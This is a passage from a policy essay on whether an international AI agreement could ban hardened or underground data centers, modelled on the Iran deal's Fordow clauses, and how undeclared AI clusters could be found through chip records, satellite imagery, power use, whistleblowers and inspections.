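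Even so, they worry that a rumour of such a project would be enough to alarm other states, and they recommend "formal understandings" not to build fortified data centers. They cite as a precedent the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable to retaliation.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A state cannot credibly threaten an attack it does not expect to succeed, and they list hardened underground data centers among the reasons an attack might fail. The owner might also rebuild or move the training elsewhere. They describe an opposite strategy, in which the United States would harden its AI projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously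 riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that a state whose rival had begun to hide its work might fire missiles at the wrong data center and risk nuclear escalation. It also predicts that better algorithms and distributed training will eventually make large data centers unnecessary for advancing AI, in which case neither bombing them nor a rule about bunkers would achieve much.

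In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that data centers for frontier AI are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and that spending on protection would set a developer back in the race. If a state hardened its project anyway and refused to negotiate, they wrote, others would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions.

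Hendrycks and Khoja's point about engineering is strong for now, since Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges gave off very little heat compared with 100,000 AI chips. But they also compare MAIM to American preemption against Iran's nuclear programme, which is a less encouraging example because inspectors lost their access after the bombing and Iran kept digging. Agreeing not to build bunkers would be much safer than threatening to bomb them. It would be best to agree before anyone had built one, since Iran refused to give up Fordow once it had paid for it.

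### What existing drafts say about sites

Scher and colleagues would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Countries would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them if necessary and register the location, type and number of the chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, under their existing owners.

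Some of the draft's terms concern location. Inspectors must be able to reach each site, for example within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. Countries may not scatter their chips across too many places to monitor, and they should avoid mixing AI chips with unrelated computers. None of these terms limits how deep a data center may be or how well its owner may defend it.

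The draft also omits a rule, favoured by Hendrycks and colleagues, that large data centers be built far from cities so that an attack would not endanger residents. Scher and colleagues considered this rule but decided against it because they believe governments could probably shut down an offending data center without much collateral damage, and because many data centers are already near cities. They are right about the damage if a shutdown means cutting the power, but a missile strike could harm people nearby. A remote site with a good road to an airport could satisfy both concerns.

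However, their reasons for concentrating chips in known places depend partly on those places being exposed. They write that consolidated chips are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary", and that a credible threat of losing them would deter a breakout. A country could put 100,000 chips in a declared, regularly inspected site inside a mountain and still obey all the draft's location rules. Other governments would know where the chips were but might find them very hard to disable.

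*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* comes closest to proposing a rule on hardening. It lists, as a question for future research, whether countries could agree to keep AI development out of secret or hardened facilities, for example by banning data centers "on submarines or in bunkers". No known draft treaty contains such a ban, so any comparison with the Fordow clauses is an inference about what a rule could say.

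### The owners' case for protection

Owners have good reason to want protection, because a war between other parties can destroy their customers' data. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby. Amazon was selling ordinary cloud computing there. According to Fortune (2026), the company reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. In September it said it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline, as Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

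The attacks led the UAE to reconsider a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi, one of the largest such projects outside the United States. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that officials will probably spread most of it across the country and are considering building some of it underground. They might put facilities with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The plans also include drone and missile interceptors, and probably blast-resistant concrete, backup power and backup cooling. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned. Iran had threatened the project by name in April, in a video with a map of its location.

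Some companies have commercial reasons to build underground. Salivio (2026), in *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design*, describes a design that its developer says could support up to 1,000 megawatts of computing equipment on 30 acres. The developer markets it as a way to cut long-term costs and get permits more easily, and hopes for its first deals in 2027. So far we have only the vendor's claim that the design works at that size, but if it does, it will weaken the argument that frontier data centers are too hot and too large to bury.

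A state that buries its data centers may be preparing to break an agreement, but it may also be afraid of drones, so hardening is poor evidence of hostile intent. A promise by the United States and China not to attack would not help the UAE much, because the threat comes from Iran. Iran had a similar problem in 2015 because Israel was not a party to the deal.

A workable rule would have to allow reasonable defences. Interceptors and thick concrete could stop many drones, but Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. An agreement could therefore allow these defences above ground and forbid only deep burial. Owners would be safer from a regional enemy, while the great powers could still disable the site. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited missile defences without banning them, allowing each side two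 defended areas and later one.

The agreement could also distinguish between kinds of computing. Keeping military records or bank data safe in a mountain takes storage and ordinary processors, not thousands of AI chips. Governments that wanted to use powerful AI on this data would have to send some of it to a less protected site, and many would dislike that. But owners could have protected most of what they lost in the Gulf without putting a large AI cluster underground.

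### Carrying the Fordow clauses over

The 2015 negotiators could name Fordow, so they did not have to define a protected site. A rule for data centers would need a general definition, because countries could evade a list of named sites by building under a different mountain. The definition could be based on the thickness of rock directly above the chips. It would have to specify how to measure that thickness, since published figures for Fordow's depth differ widely.

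The table compares the main Fordow terms with the closest terms in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which apply to all large AI clusters, protected or not.

| | Fordow | Draft agreement on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Banned activity | All uranium enrichment and related research | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of models that predate the agreement |
| Banned inputs | All nuclear material | No general ban on data, models or chips |
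| Retained machines | 1,044 old centrifuges | Any number of registered chips |
| Removed connections | Some uranium piping | Possible limits on links between chips |
| Permitted use | Stable isotopes in 348 centrifuges | Running existing models, and smaller training runs |
| Access | Daily, if inspectors wished | Continuous monitoring on site |

A site rule could prohibit all training in protected data centers, just as the deal prohibited all enrichment at Fordow while allowing some at Natanz. Inspectors would then not have to work out how large a training run was. The draft's definition of training already covers any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including small adjustments to finished models.

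But this would still miss some of the most worrying work. Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Much of that research, such as writing code and analysing results, is inference. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought models were not obviously capable enough for such research to matter much, but warned that the agreement would need controls on inference once they were. Models have improved greatly since, so a rule written now would have to cover both training and inference. Scher and colleagues expect controls on inference to be much harder to verify, because inspectors would have to judge what a model was doing as well as whether someone was training a new one.

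**Banned inputs.** The ban on nuclear material worked well at Fordow because uranium is heavy, leaves traces and was not needed for isotope production. None of this is true of data and AI models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so it fits on a portable drive and could also be sent over the data center's ordinary network connection. An operator who is allowed to run a model must already have it on site and could use it as the starting point for further training.

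Chips are a much better counterpart to uranium because they are physical objects with serial numbers, a few companies make nearly all of them, and inspectors can count them. The simplest strong rule would ban any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents from a deeply buried site. It could use the draft's definition, which counts a cluster's total capacity whether or not its owner calls the hardware AI chips. This would prevent arguments about labels, as the term "nuclear material" did for natural uranium.

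An owner might ask to keep some AI chips in a bunker, as Iran kept centrifuges at Fordow, but negotiators would have trouble agreeing on a safe number. To get a year's warning of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run, they could allow only about 32 H100-equivalents, but if they were worried only about 10²⁷ FLOP runs, they could allow about 32,000. Nuclear negotiators could start from the amount of uranium needed for one bomb, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI.

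The safe number of chips would also fall over time. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 32,000 chips would have to drop to about 130 after five years. Their draft restricts AI research partly to slow this trend. Without such restrictions, a limit fixed for 15 years, like the one at Fordow, would soon be too high.

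**Removed connections.** With 2025 methods, training a large model across many chips required much faster links between them than inference did. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that low-bandwidth cables could limit a data center to inference. This is the closest physical counterpart to removing the pipes at Fordow. Inspectors could see that the fast cables and switches were missing, and the owner would have to bring back and reinstall them before starting a large training run.

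Because Iran could quickly refit the pipes it had stored at Fordow, a rule for data centers should make owners keep the fast networking equipment far from the site. But the rule could not slow the links inside a single server rack without making large models difficult to run. One rack of 72 chips, each no better than an H100, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over five months. Distributed training methods that work over slow connections would weaken the rule further, so the draft bans research on them.

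**Permitted use.** This clause would be the hardest to apply to a data center. At Fordow, Iran had to bring in uranium and reconnect pipes before it could use the isotope cascades for enrichment, and inspectors could watch it do so. In a data center with fast connections, the operator could stop serving an existing model and start training a new one on the same chips, with the same power supply and cooling, without bringing anything into the building. The change would probably take hours at most, though this estimate is based on the chips' general design, not on measurements. Some chips are built mainly for inference, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open question whether they would be practical for training. If they were not, a rule could allow only those chips.

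Otherwise, inspectors would have to detect the change from its effects. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models one way to do this from a site's power use. Power use has a characteristic rhythm during training, whereas inference spreads its fluctuations over a wide range of frequencies. In the model, inference produces stronger fluctuations than training in the relevant range, but with only about a tenth of the contrast. The rhythm could be a useful warning sign, but an operator might be able to hide it by running other work at the same time.

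Inspectors could also ask the operator to declare its work, and they could then repeat part of it on other computers to check the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that this would require a data center all sides trust, perhaps a new one in a neutral country. Each side would fear that a company in the chip supply chain had built in a hidden weakness. Resolving that could take years of joint work, which makes this check far harder than testing a pipe for uranium.

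**Access.** Daily visits were frequent enough for Fordow, where a breakout would have taken months or years. In the 24 hours between visits, 100,000 H100-equivalents could do more than eight times the computation the draft allows for a single training run. Scher and colleagues therefore propose continuous monitoring with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. At a protected site, the chips should be off by default until monitoring has proved reliable.

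The draft also mentions chips that the coalition could disable remotely. For a data center in a bunker, a remote switch could partly replace the threat of bombing, since it would work even though the rock protected the chips from drones. However, the technology is not ready, and an owner who kept the chips inside its own mountain would have plenty of opportunity to tamper with them. Many governments would also refuse to let a rival turn off computers they depended on.

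To make the agreement acceptable to armed forces and intelligence agencies, the draft makes an exception for sensitive facilities, giving foreign inspectors less physical access and relying more on automated checks. This exception would be particularly dangerous for protected sites, because sensitive facilities are the ones governments are most likely to put underground. A site rule would have to say that the exception does not apply to bunkers. A government unwilling to admit inspectors would then have to keep its large AI clusters somewhere else.

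## Could undeclared AI data centers be found?

A ban on AI chips in bunkers would achieve little if an owner could run the same chips in a building that inspectors didn't know about. Governments could probably find an undeclared data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and perhaps one with 10,000. Smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings from outside, so inspectors would depend mainly on chip records and people who know about the site.

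### Tracing the chips

Inspectors could start with the chips, because only a few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, and that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. An agreement could require monitors to follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data center. If that worked, inspectors would only have to search for chips sold before the agreement began.

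For those older chips, Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers, server manufacturers and distributors, and comparing them with what owners declared. Foreign inspectors would check samples of the records. Scher and colleagues argue that even secret government projects probably bought their chips through channels that investigators could trace at some point.

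Koopmanschap and Barten use ownership figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

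This limit is loose. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a million H100s could finish a banned training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 minutes, and one of 10²⁷ FLOP in 12 days. The limit also depends on known owners being honest, because Epoch AI traced the 15.7 million chips to companies, not buildings. Some of them could be at undeclared sites without affecting the totals.

The totals are uncertain too. Epoch AI bases its chip figures on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An error of 5 percent in the worldwide total would add or remove another million chips. Smuggling makes the records even less reliable, and Scher and colleagues think 100,000 to 1 million H100s have probably reached China that way. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot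 know how China uses its chips without something like a rule requiring suppliers to identify their customers.

Chip accounting therefore works better for controlling new chips than for finding old ones. It would be more useful if governments began collecting the records before they reached an agreement.

### Looking for power and heat

An H100 chip draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. With the rest of the equipment, 100,000 of them need about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A site that size needs heavy transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images.

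Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that a rack of AI chips can use more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack. Operators carry the heat away in liquid and release it through large equipment outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Infrared images may also help, because the chips run constantly and the building can stay at nearly the same temperature all day.

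Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centers down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and they usually serve very large buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building would be unusual.

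A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 needs only ordinary commercial air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten support their 10-megawatt figure with a test of an automated classifier by Joshua Clymer, which searched satellite images for data centers. It found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. They acknowledge that one test does not establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

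Electricity records provide a separate check because data centers, unlike most commercial buildings, draw roughly the same power day and night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. Scher and colleagues propose sending inspectors to sites with unusually high consumption, even those that appear to be aluminium smelters.

It would be practical to find large undeclared AI data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and inspectors could conceivably visit them all. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, the power used by about 100 H100 chips. Most of these would have nothing to do with AI.

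Sensors near a suspected underground data center might pick up vibrations from its fans and cooling compressors. The sensors have to be close to the site, so they would be useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a whole country. Intelligence agencies also have ways to detect underground construction, though these may not show whether the tunnels are for computers.

### Estimates by size

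The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, has a version of the draft agreement with comments on how hard it would be to find clusters of different sizes. The table lists these comments alongside the conclusions of Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Comments on the draft agreement | Koopmanschap and Barten |
|---|---|---|---|
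| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | Hard to hide | Difficult to conceal, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 to 13 MW | Intelligence services could probably locate it | Mostly detectable if the owner is not hiding it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Unclear | Much harder to distinguish from other buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Quite difficult below this size | No distinctive outward sign |

The two sources largely agree, but this is not strong confirmation, because both rely on the same visible signs and neither reports a search for sites a government was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is actively hiding it.

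Scher and colleagues would start monitoring the largest clusters first, because a few sites hold most of the chips. Their deadlines closely follow how long a cluster of each size would need to finish a banned training run.

| Clusters covered | Deadline for monitoring | Time for the smallest of them to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| Above 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
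| Above 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| Above 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The schedule is sensible, but the match holds only for the smallest clusters in each row. A cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents would not have to be under monitoring until day 10, but it could finish a banned run in less than two and a half days, so inspectors might find some clusters only after a banned run was complete.

Clusters of that size could become more important as developers get better at training one model across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power needed for 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts, below the range in which Clymer's classifier worked. It therefore recommends both tracking chips and searching for buildings, but gives priority to tracking chips.

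### What public tracking has found

Epoch AI's public database gives some idea of what outsiders can find without secret intelligence. In November 2025 it covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44 percent of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten still cite the original 15 percent, so they understate what public tracking can achieve.

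Epoch AI's analysts begin their searches with sources such as company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other organisations' databases. After the *New York Times* reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they looked through satellite images of Madison County for newly cleared land and found buildings that matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft data centers near a Meta project they were studying in Ohio.

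The same methods work in China, at least for a site that is not secret. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Analysts used the blur of turning fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside to judge when its buildings started operating. But builders started clearing the land after an official ceremony in 2023, and the estimates also drew on Huawei's own disclosures.

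Epoch AI acknowledges that some data centers are too obscure for it to find. Many sites are smaller than 100 megawatts, and together they could provide a lot of computing power. Some larger sites are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. This weakens the assumption that clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents always have conspicuous cooling, although Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less practical as chips use more power.

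Even when analysts find a site, they can misread it. They once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. Epoch AI now says that about 80 percent of its estimates of computer power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It also often cannot tell which company is using the chips.

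Satellite images therefore work better as a check on declarations than as a substitute for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in the UAE and Tennessee with official announcements, and found that the announcements did not always match activity at the sites. It cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who had argued that images reveal little about the number or type of chips inside. Both points are right, and an agreement that limits chips would still need inspectors to go in and count them.

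The 46 percent coverage is a poor measure of how many sites a government could find. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest data centers and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. An intelligence agency would have far more money and could use non-public sources. But Epoch AI has mainly studied companies that needed permits and often wanted publicity, so its success is weak evidence of how well a search for a secret military site would go.

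### Suppliers and whistleblowers

A large data center also involves many people. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers in July 2025. Epoch AI argues that such numbers make modern AI sites of this size much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project, so the common comparison between them is misleading.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. Three would use security features in the chips or devices attached to them, and the other three would use whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The paper describes satellite images, supplier documents and inspections for hidden clusters as useful additions, but too limited or too easy to evade to count as separate layers.

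Data centers need many specialised parts besides chips, so suppliers' public statements and confidential records could point to an undeclared site. Inspectors could also check whether an organisation's spending made sense. Owners could forge these documents, but more people would then have to keep quiet.

A whistleblower program could give employees regular private meetings with inspectors, a way to report anonymously, and financial rewards. AI developers employ enough people to make this worthwhile. OpenAI publicly credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for its first Gemini models. These counts may not include the people who built or maintained the data centers.

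Whistleblowers could be especially helpful in finding small clusters, because they don't have to rely on visible signs such as large cooling towers. Scher and colleagues rate them very useful for international verification at every size down to 16 H100-equivalents. That seems optimistic for a state that can choose a few loyal employees and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes are, and warn that automation could reduce the number of people who know about a project.

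National intelligence agencies would probably have to provide many of the leads. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from governments. An AI agency would also rely on governments for information, since states would be unlikely to let it run its own spies. It would need to check their tips, because a government might use a false accusation to get inspectors into a rival's military site.

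### Inspecting suspect sites and new buildings

Inspectors who enter a suspected site should easily recognise a large data center by its server racks and cooling equipment, according to Scher and colleagues. Inspectors could then count the chips and compare their serial numbers with sales records.

Getting inspectors into an undeclared data center may be harder than finding it. The IAEA has known about Iran's Isfahan enrichment plant since June 2025 but has never inspected it. An AI agreement would need a deadline for access and a penalty for refusal, or a state could keep inspectors out of a suspected site.

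Inspectors would also have to make sure that a declared data center did not contain an undeclared cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of design information verification, in which inspectors compare information about a facility's design with the actual building, including during construction. In nuclear plants they look for hidden rooms and piping, and in data centers they would look for hidden rooms that could house extra chips.

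The timing of these visits matters because finished walls and floors can cover what inspectors need to see. When Iran disclosed Fordow in 2009, construction was already advanced, so inspectors could compare the plans with the plant but had missed most of the work. Owners of data centers would have to submit their plans before building began, and inspectors might need to visit often because construction can be quick. Builders reportedly completed Colossus 1, an AI data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days.

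Inspectors could also check whether the power supply and cooling matched the declared number of chips. A site with 10,000 H100s should need about 13 megawatts, so inspectors would want to know why its owner had installed equipment for 20. The owner might have a good reason, such as plans to expand. A mix of old and new chips would also make the site's power needs harder to calculate.

Measurements inside the site would be much more useful than satellite estimates. With an error of a factor of 1.4, a satellite estimate might not distinguish 100,000 chips from 140,000, and the extra 40,000 chips would be a large cluster by themselves. Design checks could help reduce this uncertainty at declared sites, but they would not reveal a separate, undeclared building.

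### Comparison with nuclear sites

Large AI data centers are much easier than enrichment plants to find by their power use. A modern centrifuge plant uses roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Even if Iran's machines needed ten times as much, Fordow's estimated 5,450 SWU a year in May 2025 would have required an average of about 0.3 megawatts, enough for around 240 H100s and their supporting equipment. A data center with 100,000 H100s would use more than 400 times as much.

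Inspectors are more likely to find evidence after the fact at a nuclear site than at a data center. Uranium particles can remain for years, as they did in the forgotten ventilation duct at Iran's Kalaye Electric workshop, but AI chips leave no such residue. An empty hall with racks and a very large power supply would be suspicious, but inspectors could not tell from it how many chips had been there or what they had computed. The 24 days that the 2015 deal allowed for resolving access disputes would therefore be far too long for a data center.

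The supply of chips is easier to monitor, because most countries have to import them, whereas Iran could mine uranium and make its own centrifuges. China is the most important exception, since Huawei makes its own AI chips and uses them at Horinger. Inspectors would need to monitor Huawei's production as well as TSMC's.

A gap in the records could be very hard to repair, as it was with Iran's centrifuges after 2021. Chip inspectors would start with such a gap, because millions of chips were in use before anyone began tracking them for an agreement.

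### Untested methods

No government has publicly shown that it can find an AI data center that a state is determined to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that researchers have not studied deliberate concealment enough. Their analysis also leaves out legal obstacles and how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start soonest, because they need little new technology. Baker and colleagues want developers of the technical methods to run pilot projects first, then have independent experts try to defeat those methods before anyone mass-produces the equipment. Most of this work had barely begun when they wrote in 2025.

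Search methods would be cheaper to test. A government could give analysts satellite images and electricity records for one region and ask them to find every AI cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents, without telling them where the known ones are. Inspectors could then compare the results with chip owners' records. This trial would give a much better estimate of what the methods miss than a classifier test with four small sites, though it would not show how well they work against a hostile state.
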